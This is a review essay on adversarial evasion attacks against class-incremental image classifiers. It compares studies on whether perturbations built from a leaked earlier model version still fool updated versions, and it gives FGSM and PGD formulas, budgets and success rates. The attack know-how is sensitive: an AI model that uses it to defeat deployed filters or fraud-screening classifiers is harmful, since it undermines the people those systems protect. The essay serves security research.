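# Evasion attacks in continual learning: do adversarial examples made against one model still work after later learning steps?

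## Background: models that keep learning classes, and inputs made to fool them

Class-incremental learning trains one classifier in steps, each of which adds new classes to those it already recognises. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Research on the two subjects developed mostly separately, and Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, still described the security of class-incremental models as under-examined.

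Suppose a company trains a classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and adds the classes ten at a time. After the first learning step, the model can distinguish ten classes, including rabbits and trains. An attacker obtains a copy of this model and alters a photograph of a rabbit until the copy labels it a train. After nine more steps, the company's model covers all 100 classes. The attacker, who has never had access to this newer version, submits the old altered photograph to it. Researchers disagree on whether the attack will still work. Kim and Lee found that such examples largely keep working, while Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, found that most existing attacks lose their effectiveness as classes are added.

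The source model is the attacker's copy, and the later model is the version in use. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds an example against the source model and tries it on the later one. In a direct attack, the attacker builds the example against the model it is meant to fool.

### Training one model in steps

In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) set three conditions for a class-incremental method. It must be able to train on a stream in which examples of different classes appear at different times, provide a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far at any moment, and keep its computing and memory needs bounded, or growing very slowly, as classes accumulate. The last condition rules out the obvious solution of storing every image and retraining on the whole collection whenever a new class arrives.

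Joint training, the obvious solution, is still common. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch at intervals and accept the cost. Continual learning, the broader practice of training one model on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to earlier data, is attractive where retraining is too expensive, where privacy or storage limits prevent it, or where small devices have to learn on the spot. Experiments on attacking continual learning use benchmark datasets, and it is unclear how many deployed systems learn this way.

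Special methods are necessary because networks forget. Training on new data moves the weights towards values that suit the new task, and usually away from those that suited the old one. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and by Ratcliff in 1990, showed that accuracy on the old material collapsed after only a little training on the new. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and co-workers had guessed in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks if the trainer mixes their data, so forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity. Methods that strongly preserve old classes often make it harder for the network to learn new ones.

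The difficulty of the problem depends on what the model receives at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) distinguishes three cases, illustrated here with Split MNIST, a benchmark that divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs. In task-incremental learning, each image comes with the number of its pair, so the model only has to choose between two digits, such as zero and one. In domain-incremental learning, the model does not get the pair number, but it only has to decide whether the digit is odd or even, which is the same question for every pair. In class-incremental learning, the model does not get the pair number and must choose among all ten digits.

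Much of the added difficulty of class-incremental learning comes from having to distinguish classes that never appear together in training. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that first learns to recognize pianos and guitars, then saxophones and violins. It must then tell violins from guitars, although no learning step contained both.

The scenario also matters for an attacker. When the task number is supplied, an operator can keep a separate network for each task and never change the old ones. Nothing is forgotten, and an old adversarial example works on the old network exactly as before. In class-incremental learning, all classes share the same output layer, so later steps can change how the model classifies even the oldest images. The number of possible wrong answers also grows, from 9 after the first step on CIFAR-100 to 99 after the last.

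### How the learning methods work

Most of the methods that researchers have attacked share a basic design. A feature extractor $\varphi$ turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, $\varphi(x)$. A final layer holds one weight vector $w_y$ for each class $y$ and scores the class by the product $w_y^\top \varphi(x)$. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

Plain fine-tuning continues training this network on only the new classes. Each update changes $\varphi$ to suit the new pictures, and Rebuffi and colleagues point out that the old weight vectors then no longer match the features they multiply. This makes the scores for old classes unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 with ten classes per step. It averaged 26.23% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 58.38% for a simple form of replay.

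Replay means storing some old pictures and mixing them into later training. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, becomes the sum of one term for the new pictures and one for the stored ones. The store can be fairly small because a network usually needs less training to retain a class than to learn it.

In distillation, the trainer keeps the previous model, or a record of its outputs, and adds a penalty that grows as the updated model departs from it. Some versions compare final scores, and others compare features inside the network.

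iCaRL, the method that Rebuffi and colleagues introduced, combines replay with distillation. It has a fixed budget of $K$ stored pictures, so that after $t$ classes each class has about $K/t$ of them, and it chooses pictures whose average features come close to the average for the whole class. During an update one part of the loss teaches the new classes, while another holds the network to its earlier scores for the old ones. The output layer plays no part in the final label. iCaRL averages the features of each class's stored pictures and gives a new picture the label of the nearest average:

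$$y^* = \arg\min_y \lVert \varphi(x) - \mu_y \rVert$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the average for class $y$. iCaRL recomputes these averages with the current $\varphi$, so they change with the features, which avoids the mismatch that makes fine-tuning fail.

GDumb is a much cruder method, which Prabhu, Torr and Dokania proposed in *GDumb* partly as a criticism of their field. A sampler fills a fixed-size memory and keeps the classes balanced. When the memory is full and a new class arrives, it discards pictures from whichever class has the most. When predictions are needed, a new network trains from scratch on only the stored pictures. GDumb outperformed many methods designed for continual learning. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) reasonably questions whether it counts as continual learning, since no knowledge passes from one trained network to the next. Two successive GDumb models can have the same architecture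 and share many training pictures, but the second inherits no weights from the first. GDumb is therefore a useful comparison for testing whether old attacks keep working because of inherited weights.

ER-ACE, short for experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy, is a small change to ordinary replay. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, looked at what happens in the first few updates after a new class appears. Pictures of the unfamiliar class tend to land among the feature clusters of old classes. Ordinary replay scores every picture against every class, and the resulting correction shoves the old clusters out of place, even though it is the new pictures that are badly placed. ER-ACE therefore uses two different comparisons:

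$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce}(X^{\text{stored}},\, C_{\text{old}} \cup C_{\text{current}}) + \mathcal{L}_{ce}(X^{\text{new}},\, C_{\text{current}})$$

The first argument of each term is a batch of pictures, and the second is the set of classes over which the loss is computed. For new pictures, this set contains only the classes in the incoming batch, so the loss does not penalize the old classes. For stored pictures it contains all classes, which lets the network learn to separate old from new. A related method, ER-AML, applies the same asymmetry through a loss that acts directly on distances between features.

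*PODNet* (Douillard, Cord and colleagues, 2020) applies distillation at nearly every level of the network, comparing the current model with its previous version in the intermediate layers as well as in the final features. For the intermediate values, it compares only their sums along the image's width and, separately, along its height, because forcing each value to stay the same would leave no room for new classes. It also stores a few pictures per class and represents each class by several reference vectors instead of one, so that a shift in the features does less damage. PODNet is designed for long runs of small updates, up to 50 on CIFAR-100.

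### Making an adversarial example

An attacker makes an adversarial example by changing an input that the model classifies correctly. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe the change as practically imperceptible to a person. To keep it that small, attack methods limit its size with a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). In the studies of old attacks, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255, which Kim and Lee chose for CIFAR-100, lets each value move by at most 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Liu and colleagues allowed 32/255, citing common practice for attacks on models that the attacker cannot inspect. For the black-and-white digits of MNIST, Kim and Lee used 0.3, nearly a third of the full range.

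An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. If the attacker wants the model to classify the rabbit as a train and it answers "shrew" instead, the attack succeeds only by the untargeted definition.

The simplest way to find the change is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss $J$. FGSM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, in a single step:

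$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$. If the loss were linear around $x$, this would be the best possible attack that changes no value by more than $\varepsilon$, and it would raise the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. A CIFAR-100 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so small changes to each can add up to a large effect. The targeted version replaces the true label with the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for the target falls.

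Real loss surfaces bend, and one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{\tau+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{\tau} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{\tau}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ is their size. The projection $\Pi$ keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Kim and Lee took 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-100, and set $\alpha$ to $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps. The steps then add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so if the attack starts from the clean image, the projection has no effect, and a pixel value changes by the full $\varepsilon$ only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. PGD with larger steps can explore more of the allowed region. Kim and Lee's version is rather mild, so its results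 may well be close to those of FGSM.

AutoAttack combines four attacks that have different weaknesses. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and differ in the loss they use. The third, FAB, looks for a small change that moves the picture across the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients and instead queries the model with altered pictures. AutoAttack runs them with fixed settings and returns the first altered picture that succeeds, so researchers don't have to tune an attack by hand and results are easier to reproduce.

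All of these are evasion attacks, which act on a trained model at test time and leave its training data untouched. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data. Backdoor attacks manipulate the model, often through poisoned data, so that it later responds to a hidden trigger.

### What the attacker has to work with

FGSM and PGD need the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and computing it requires the model's weights. Someone who holds the current weights can attack the current model directly. The attacker in the CIFAR-100 case holds only the weights from the first step, so they compute the gradient from those and use the later model only when they submit the finished picture. This is called a white-box attack (one with full access) on the source model and a black-box attack (one without access to the weights) on the later model. It requires less access than many black-box attacks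 because the attacker doesn't need to send the later model any trial pictures while building the example.

The two studies make somewhat different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can use. Kim and Lee assume that the attacker knows which classes each step added, but they test an old attack only on pictures from classes that the source model had already learned, so knowing future classes helps the attacker little. Liu and colleagues give the attacker the first model and the names of all classes in the sequence, including those the first model has yet to learn. Their attacker cannot see the training data or how the operator updates the model, but may use public pictures of other classes and CLIP, a public model that relates images to text. Of these assumptions, access to the future class names favours the attacker most. A company may well announce what its next version will recognise,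 but someone who had only found an old model file would have to guess the names.

Both studies assume that the attacker already has the old copy. A developer might publish the weights of a first version and then keep the improved ones private. An employee or an intruder might leak a file that the company has since replaced. Or someone might extract the model from a phone or camera that carries it. This last route is less convincing, because a person who can extract the first version from a device can often extract the update too, and would then do better to attack the updated model directly. The threat is most realistic where the attacker lost access after the early version, as with weights that were once public, or where the altered pictures are already in circulation and the attacker cannot replace them with better ones.

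## The view that old adversarial examples keep working

Kim and Lee say that an attacker who has only an old copy of a class-incremental model can still fool the current one. Each learning step continues training an existing network, so successive versions usually have much more in common than two models trained separately. On this view, a change to an image that makes the old version misclassify it will usually make the new one misclassify it too. Kim and Lee call attacks made with an old version comparable in performance to attacks made with the current weights. Bunzel and Schwarte (2025), in *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, reached a similar conclusion on a dataset with fewer classes.

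Kim and Lee credit Khan and colleagues with first showing that continual learners are open to attack, and several later papers tried to train more resistant models. Kim and Lee read all of this work as assuming that the attacker builds each example against the current model. They instead tested examples built against earlier versions of the model, and call these stage-transferred attacks.

### Kim and Lee's experiment

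Kim and Lee trained models on two benchmarks. Split-MNIST has five learning steps, each with two digits. For these simple pictures they used a multi-layer perceptron, a network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Split-CIFAR100 has ten learning steps of ten classes each, and for it they used a network based on ResNet, a common and much deeper design for photographs. On each benchmark they trained with iCaRL, GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML, and chose the settings so that the models performed about as well as in the original papers. All four methods store old pictures, so the experiment does not cover methods that don't.

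They kept a copy of the model after every learning step. For each copy, they used its weights to alter test pictures with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. They then submitted the altered pictures to the final model, which had learned all the classes. They could have targeted any model after the first, but used only the last to keep the analysis simple. On CIFAR-100, the final model is nine learning steps past the first copy and one step past the ninth. When the attacker's copy is the final model itself, the attack is direct, and its success rate is the baseline for the other attacks.

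Kim and Lee define the attack success rate, ASR, from step $a$ to the final step $T$ as follows:

$$\text{ASR}_{a \to T} = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{1:a}} \mathbb{1}[f_T(x) = y]\;\mathbb{1}[f_T(x'_a) \neq y]}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{1:a}} \mathbb{1}[f_T(x) = y]}$$

Here $D_{1:a}$ is the set of test pictures $x$, with their true labels $y$, from every class learned up to step $a$. The attacker makes the altered picture $x'_a$ from $x$ using the weights from step $a$, and $f_T(x)$ is the label that the final model gives to $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 when it is false. The denominator counts the unaltered pictures that the final model labels correctly, and the numerator counts how many of those it gets wrong after the attacker alters them.

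CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class, so the first ten classes supply 1,000. Suppose the final model still recognises 500 of these, and the attack makes it misclassify 350 of the 500. The attack's success rate is 350/500, or 0.70. The other 500 pictures are excluded because the model had already forgotten them. Kim and Lee chose this measure over plain accuracy because a model that has forgotten half its old classes would have low accuracy on them even without an attack.

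The formula counts any wrong answer as a success, so all the attacks are untargeted. It also doesn't require the altered picture to have fooled the source model, so the denominator may include pictures on which the attack never worked. Among examples that did fool the source model, the share that still fool the final model is probably higher than the published rate, which favours the view that old examples keep working.

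### Results on CIFAR-100

The table gives success rates on the final CIFAR-100 model for examples from the first and fifth learning steps, with the direct attack for comparison.

| Method | Attack | From step 1 | From step 5 | Direct (step 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | FGSM | 0.697 | 0.773 | 0.836 |
| GDumb | FGSM | 0.701 | 0.708 | 0.802 |
| ER-ACE | FGSM | 0.836 | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| ER-AML | FGSM | 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.745 |
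| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.928 |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 0.110 | 0.533 | 0.968 |
| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 0.443 | 0.363 | 0.862 |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 0.273 | 0.327 | 0.835 |

The FGSM figures are the best evidence for the view. The first iCaRL model was trained on ten classes, and the final one on 100. Images altered using the first model's weights still fooled the final model in 69.7% of the cases that count, compared with 83.6% for images altered using the final model's own weights. Using weights nine learning steps out of date therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by about 14 percentage points. With ER-AML, the drop was about one point. The PGD results are similar, with success rates of 70.2% to 84.0% using the first model's weights and 78.3% to 94.4% using the final model's.

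Kim and Lee write that GDumb's rates are 0.697 and 0.836, but their table lists those rates for iCaRL and gives 0.701 and 0.802 for GDumb. This error doesn't weaken their argument, because GDumb's correct rates are closer together.

GDumb retrains from scratch, so its final model inherited no weights from the first one. It still misclassified the old FGSM examples about as often as the final iCaRL model did, so inherited weights can't be the whole reason these examples keep working.

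For ER-ACE, examples from the first step succeeded slightly more often than the direct attack, at 0.836 against 0.795. The first-step rate covers pictures from only ten classes, which may have been easier to attack than the 100 covered by the direct rate, so the gap doesn't show that an old copy is more useful to an attacker than the current weights. For GDumb, FGSM examples from steps 1 to 8 succeeded at rates between 0.677 and 0.733, but those from step 9 succeeded at 0.972, far above the direct rate of 0.802. The tenth GDumb model inherits no more weights from the ninth than from the eighth, and Kim and Lee don't explain the jump, so the step 9 rate is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

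AutoAttack is the strongest of the three as a direct attack, with rates above 0.83 for every method, but its examples transfer much worse. Against GDumb, the rate falls from 0.968 for the direct attack to 0.110 for examples from the first step. Only iCaRL's final model remains highly vulnerable to first-step AutoAttack examples, at 0.648. Kim and Lee state that old attacks perform comparably to direct ones, but both cases they highlight in their discussion are FGSM attacks, and the statement does not hold for AutoAttack.

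This is probably because AutoAttack stops as soon as the source model misclassifies a picture, so the picture may lie only just across the boundary between two classes. A small shift in that boundary during later training can then put the picture back on the correct side. FGSM always uses the full perturbation budget, so its pictures often end up further past the boundary.

This weakness of AutoAttack does little to protect an operator, however, because an attacker can choose another attack, and FGSM needs the least computation of the three. Security depends on the best attack that an old copy makes possible. By that standard, every learning method on CIFAR-100 failed on at least 70% of the pictures that count, even with examples from the first learning step.

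Kim and Lee also say that examples from recent copies transfer better than examples from older ones. The FGSM rates for iCaRL fit this well, since they never fall from one step to the next. ER-ACE does not fit, because its two highest FGSM rates come from the two oldest copies. The rates for GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML all drop from step 2 to step 3 and again from step 6 to step 7. Three different training methods are unlikely to show drops at the same steps by chance, so the cause may be the classes added to the test set at those steps. If so, the age of the copy explains less of the variation on CIFAR-100 than Kim and Lee suggest.

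### Results on MNIST

The effect of age is much clearer on Split-MNIST. FGSM examples made on successive iCaRL models reached 0.774, 0.895, 0.927 and 0.941 on the final model, compared with 0.953 for the direct attack. Kim and Lee cite the first and last of these numbers as evidence that old attacks remain effective.

The results for the other three methods support this view less well. Direct FGSM attacks were already weak against them, with success rates of only 0.131 on GDumb, 0.155 on ER-ACE and 0.141 on ER-AML. Examples from the first step succeeded at rates of 0.076, 0.087 and 0.020, so they lost between two fifths and six sevenths of their effectiveness over four learning steps. An attacker with the first ER-AML model would fool the final one with only two pictures in a hundred.

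The success rates of the direct attacks are puzzling. Undefended networks usually fail badly under a budget as large as 0.3, yet even AutoAttack, with full access, fooled these three models at most 19% of the time. Kim and Lee do not discuss why iCaRL was so fragile on MNIST and the others so robust. I would therefore give the CIFAR-100 results more weight, because the direct attacks there worked as expected and a ten-step sequence is closer to the situation that worries people who hold this view.

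Kim and Lee attribute the lasting effect to the similarity between successive models, together with a growing fragility as classes accumulate.

### Bunzel and Schwarte's experiment

Bunzel and Schwarte (TrustCom 2025) used FGSM and PGD to attack a class-incremental model on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. According to their abstract, adversarial examples made during training remained largely effective across the learning steps. This agrees with what Kim and Lee, a separate team, found for the same two attacks.

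The agreement is hard to evaluate from the abstract, which gives no success rates for the old examples, no perturbation budget and no definition of success, and does not name the learning methods. "Largely" could describe a drop in success rate of a few percentage points or of thirty.

Unlike the other study, Bunzel and Schwarte's reports that the success of an old example depended on how closely the newly added classes resembled the ones the model already knew. The success rate sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The abstract does not specify which kind of new class had which effect, and similar classes could plausibly have either. Suppose a model that knows cats learns dogs. "Dog" is now a wrong answer close to "cat", so the model might classify a slightly altered picture of a cat as a dog. But to separate cats from dogs, the network may also have to change the features by which it recognises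 cats, and the old alteration may not disturb the new ones. The number of learning steps since the attacker obtained the copy is therefore not enough to predict whether an attack will work, because what the model learned in those steps also matters. Kim and Lee average over all the classes that the source model knew, which would hide such differences between classes.

### An earlier use of the same effect

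Before either attack study appeared, Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024) had relied on old adversarial examples to repair a model in their work on forgetting. In *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, they wanted to update a class-incremental model without storing any old pictures. Their classifier, like iCaRL's, gives a picture the label of the nearest class average. After a learning step, the features of the old classes have moved, and the operator cannot recompute the averages without old pictures.

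Their solution is to turn new pictures into stand-ins for old ones. For each old class $y$, they take the 100 new pictures whose features lie closest to the old average $\mu_y$. They then alter these pictures, using the old feature extractor $\varphi_{\text{old}}$, until their features lie closer still:

$$x' \leftarrow x' - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{x'} L}{\lVert \nabla_{x'} L \rVert_2}, \qquad L = \lVert \varphi_{\text{old}}(x') - \mu_y \rVert_2^2$$

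This is a targeted attack with the old class as its target. Three repetitions are enough, and the method keeps only the pictures that the old model now assigns to class $y$. It then passes them through both the old and the new feature extractor and takes the average difference as an estimate of how far the class has moved:

$$\mu_y^{\text{new}} = \mu_y + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'} \big(\varphi_{\text{new}}(x') - \varphi_{\text{old}}(x')\big)$$

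where $n$ is the number of pictures kept. The method can work only if pictures altered to resemble an old class in the old model still behave like that class in the new one. Goswami and colleagues call this property continual adversarial transferability. They attribute it to distillation, which keeps the new model close to the old one.

They checked the estimates against the true movement of the averages, calculated from the real old pictures. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On CIFAR-100 in five learning steps, the similarity was around 0.9 at first and fell to an average of about 0.7 at its lowest. For an older method, which uses the new pictures without altering them, it was about 0.15 after the second step. The better estimates also improved the classifier. In the ten-step version, accuracy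 after the last step was 46.48%, compared with 41.36% for the older method.

This is limited supporting evidence for the security question. Goswami and colleagues had no reason to hide their changes, so they set no perturbation budget, and most of the changes are visible on CIFAR-100. They make new examples before each update, so each example only has to work after one learning step. They also measure the examples' positions in feature space, not how often the new model gives the target label. Still, their examples target a specific class, which is harder than causing any error, and the effect was reliable enough to build a training method on.

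*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a related effect within the training of a single model, where adversarial examples made in one epoch (one pass through the training data) keep some of their strength in later epochs.

### Why this would be a security problem

Defenders often rely on keeping a model's current weights secret. If Kim and Lee are right, a class-incremental service loses much of that protection once any earlier version leaks. The operator also gets no early warning, because the attacker sends no trial images. Old versions may survive in backups long after the operator has replaced them.

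Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, describe the same threat from the owner's side. An attacker has stolen a deployed model, and the owner has noticed and is putting a replacement into service. The attacker knows everything about the stolen version but nothing about the new one. The owner wants the stolen copy to give the attacker little or no advantage against the replacement. Ding and colleagues mention two systems that people have a motive to attack: image classifiers that insurers use to verify diagnoses, since some physicians overprescribe or misdiagnose, and classifiers that online platforms use to screen uploads for prohibited pictures.

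Their versions all handle the same task, and the owner trains each from scratch, so the setting is not continual learning. But the owner's requirement also applies there. An operator who learns that last year's weights have leaked might hope that later learning steps have made them useless to an attacker. The FGSM rates on CIFAR-100 suggest that ordinary class-incremental updates do not achieve this, and Kim and Lee found that adversarial training made old examples succeed less often but did not stop them.

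Ding and colleagues also consider an attacker who has collected several old versions of a model and builds each example against all of them at once. The most cautious attacker they describe submits an image only if it fools every collected version. Frequent updates give this attacker more versions to collect. Kim and Lee tested one source model at a time, so their rates don't include any gain from combining versions.

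Supporters of this view can also point to evidence from less closely related models. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026), a study of poisoned training data, cites earlier work in which transferred attacks posed a real risk even when the attacker's model differed substantially from the target. Two versions of one continually trained network would normally differ less than that.

The seriousness of the threat depends on what the attacker needs. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter may accept any harmless label, while someone committing insurance fraud may need one particular diagnosis. Kim and Lee's rates apply to the first case. Liu and colleagues, who reach the opposite conclusion about old examples, excluded untargeted attacks from their study, reasoning that a sufficient perturbation can mislead the models anyway.

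## The view that adversarial examples lose their force as classes are added

Liu and colleagues hold that most adversarial examples stop working soon after the operator starts updating the model. They study only targeted attacks, so an attack on the rabbit picture succeeds only if the model labels it a train. On their account, each update moves the region of the model's feature space that belongs to trains. The old alteration still pushes the picture towards that region's former position, so the updated model labels it either a rabbit again or some third class.

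Liu and colleagues published the paper at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in March 2026. They say they are the first to study how long attacks keep working in class-incremental learning, but Kim and Lee had made much the same claim in a paper posted three months earlier. Liu and colleagues do not cite that paper, and so do not address the high attack success rates it reports on CIFAR-100.

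### How an update could undo an attack

A targeted alteration $\delta$ works if the altered picture scores higher for the target class $t$ than for every other class $y$:

$$w_t^\top \varphi(x+\delta) > w_y^\top \varphi(x+\delta)$$

The attacker chooses $\delta$ using the first model's feature extractor $\varphi$ and weight vectors $w$, and later training changes both. Liu and colleagues call the result domain drift. A picture may now have to move further, or in a different direction, to enter the target's region. If $\delta$ points in the wrong direction, the picture ends up in some other class, and if $\delta$ is too small, the classification doesn't change.

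The drift itself is well documented. Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, named it semantic drift and used the movement of the new data to estimate how far old classes had moved. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) adds that the spread of a class's features changes as well as their average.

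*Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) compares the features of the first CIFAR-100 classes after step 1 with the features of the same classes after each later step. It uses the Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch that remains after shifting, rescaling and rotating one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible. The distance passed 0.1, the paper's limit for roughly linear drift, at the second step and climbed towards 0.35 to 0.40. The old classes therefore changed shape as well as position. The experiment used pretrained networks in which training adjusts only a few weights, so the results may not hold for the ResNets that Liu and colleagues attacked.

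Liu and colleagues cite earlier work for the drift and do not measure it in their own models. Their most direct evidence is a set of heat maps marking the parts of a picture that contribute to the target class's score. Those parts shrink as the model learns more classes. The maps illustrate the fading, but we would expect the marked parts to shrink whatever made the attack fail.

An attack can also survive drift. If the adversarial examples move together with the target class, the model still assigns them to that class. Goswami and colleagues relied on this shared movement, over one learning step at a time, when they used adversarial examples to track old classes.

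An attack can also fail without any drift, because the inequality above has to hold against more classes after every step. If a later step adds streetcars, an adversarial image of a rabbit that was classified as a train among the first ten classes may now score higher as a streetcar, even if the features and the weights for trains have not changed. Both drift and new classes can lower targeted success, so the success rates that Liu and colleagues report can't be used to tell the two causes apart.

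### The design and the measure

Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of larger photographs. They divided each dataset into ten steps of ten classes and trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100. The target was always one of the first ten classes, so the first model had already been trained on it.

They repeated the training with nine learning methods, which cover most of the families in the survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023). The methods are fine-tuning, replay, iCaRL, PODNet, three that expand the network as classes arrive (MEMO, DER and Foster), and two that correct the bias in an updated model's predictions (WA and BiC).

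For each target class the attacker makes a single perturbation and adds it to every test picture. This is called a universal perturbation, and it is a demanding kind of attack, since one pattern has to turn rabbits, bottles and clouds alike into trains. Liu and colleagues kept it within their budget of 32/255, tried it on the model after each of the ten steps and averaged the results. They call the average the sustainable attack success rate, or SASR:

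$$\text{SASR} = \frac{1}{M\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\mathbb{1}\big[f_i(x_j+\delta)=y_t\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the number of test pictures, $f_i$ is the model after step $i$, and $y_t$ is the target class. The sum starts at $i=1$, so it includes the model that the attacker holds. With $M=10$, an attack that always fools the first model but never a later one scores 10%, and so does an attack that succeeds on a tenth of the pictures at every step. A low SASR can therefore mean either that an attack faded or that it was weak from the start.

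### Which of the low averages show fading

The table gives the SASR for each attack, averaged over the nine learning methods and ten target classes. SAE (sustainable adversarial example) is the attack Liu and colleagues designed to last longer.

| Attack | Main ingredient | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Gradients of the first model | 21.64% | 20.84% |
| AIM | A trained generator network | 19.32% | 2.33% |
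| GAKer | A trained generator network | 0.62% | 0.23% |
| CGNC | A trained generator network | 0.17% | 0.06% |
| CleanSheet | General features of the target class | 3.46% | 0.05% |
| UnivIntruder | CLIP and public pictures | 32.49% | 2.11% |
| SAE | The first model, CLIP and public pictures | 50.07% | 29.71% |

The first step makes up a tenth of each average, so an attack's success rate at that step cannot be more than ten times its SASR. On CIFAR-100, GAKer succeeded on at most 6.2% of pictures against the first model and CGNC on at most 1.7%, so their success rates had little room to fall as classes were added. CleanSheet's limit was higher, at 34.6%. On ImageNet-100, the same limit applies to every attack except MI-FGSM and SAE, and the highest first-step rate it allows among the others is 23.3%, for AIM.

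UnivIntruder's 32.49% is the best result among the existing attacks, but it has little to do with an attacker's copy of the model becoming outdated. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) designed the attack to use CLIP and public images, without access to the target model. Its perturbation was never fitted to the first model, so when the attack fails, it is because the perturbation did not transfer from CLIP.

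AIM's results on CIFAR-100 are too erratic to interpret. Its success rate averaged 56.20% with WA and 48.47% with Foster, but 0.05% or less with MEMO, DER, BiC and PODNet. With BiC, that means it fooled the first model on at most 0.4% of pictures. The first learning step has no old classes to protect, so the first models should not differ much between methods. The generator probably failed in some runs, and drift cannot explain a failure on the model the attacker held.

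That leaves MI-FGSM as the fairest test among the existing attacks. It repeats the FGSM step several times and carries over momentum from earlier gradients, which keeps the search from changing direction too easily. Its success rate over the nine later CIFAR-100 models averaged about 13% if it fooled the first model every time, or about 17% if it fooled the first model 60% of the time, so it lost most of its effect in either case.

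Liu and colleagues also give an average that leaves out the first step. On this measure SAE scores 35.45%, which is 28.76 percentage points above the mean of the other six attacks. The 35.45% fits an average over the two datasets, which is 39.89% with the first step included. It cannot refer to CIFAR-100 alone, because the ten-step average there is 50.07%, so the last nine steps must average at least 44.5% even if the first step scored 100%.

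On that reading, SAE fooled the first model on about 80% of pictures and the later ones on about 35%, losing more than half of its success even though it was built to resist fading. The success rate of the other six attacks together fell from about 26% to just under 7%. These results are the paper's clearest numerical support for the claim that targeted attacks fade, because they compare the same perturbations before and after the updates.

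Adversarial examples seem to start losing force early. Liu and colleagues single out one attack, based on the meaning of the target class, that stayed above 20% for no more than 30 additional classes.

### The effect of the learning method

Averages over nine learning methods hide large differences between them. On CIFAR-100, MI-FGSM scored 7.29% with fine-tuning, 13.41% with replay and between 16% and 22% with most of the others, but 36.85% with DER and 44.17% with PODNet. On ImageNet-100, it scored 9.36% with replay and 68.02% with PODNet. Even if it fooled the first PODNet model on every ImageNet-100 picture, it must have averaged over 64% on the nine later models.

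PODNet's result fits the drift account well, because PODNet restrains more of the network than iCaRL does, and MI-FGSM scored only 17.94% with iCaRL on CIFAR-100. If old features barely move, an old perturbation should keep its direction. PODNet's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 55.65%, below the average for the nine methods, so strong retention of its classes does not alone explain why the attack kept working.

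A competing explanation is that PODNet models are easier to push into a chosen class from the beginning. On CIFAR-100, GAKer scored 5.43% with PODNet and 0.04% or less with each of the other eight methods. Measuring feature drift in all nine sets of models would have helped to decide between the two explanations, since the drift explanation predicts that attacks last longest where the features move least.

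It is unclear which method Liu and colleagues tested as DER. They list it among the methods that expand the network, but cite a paper on a replay method with the same initials. If they used the expanding method, which keeps the old feature extractor and adds a new one beside it, the 36.85% would be further evidence that attacks keep working when the old features are preserved.

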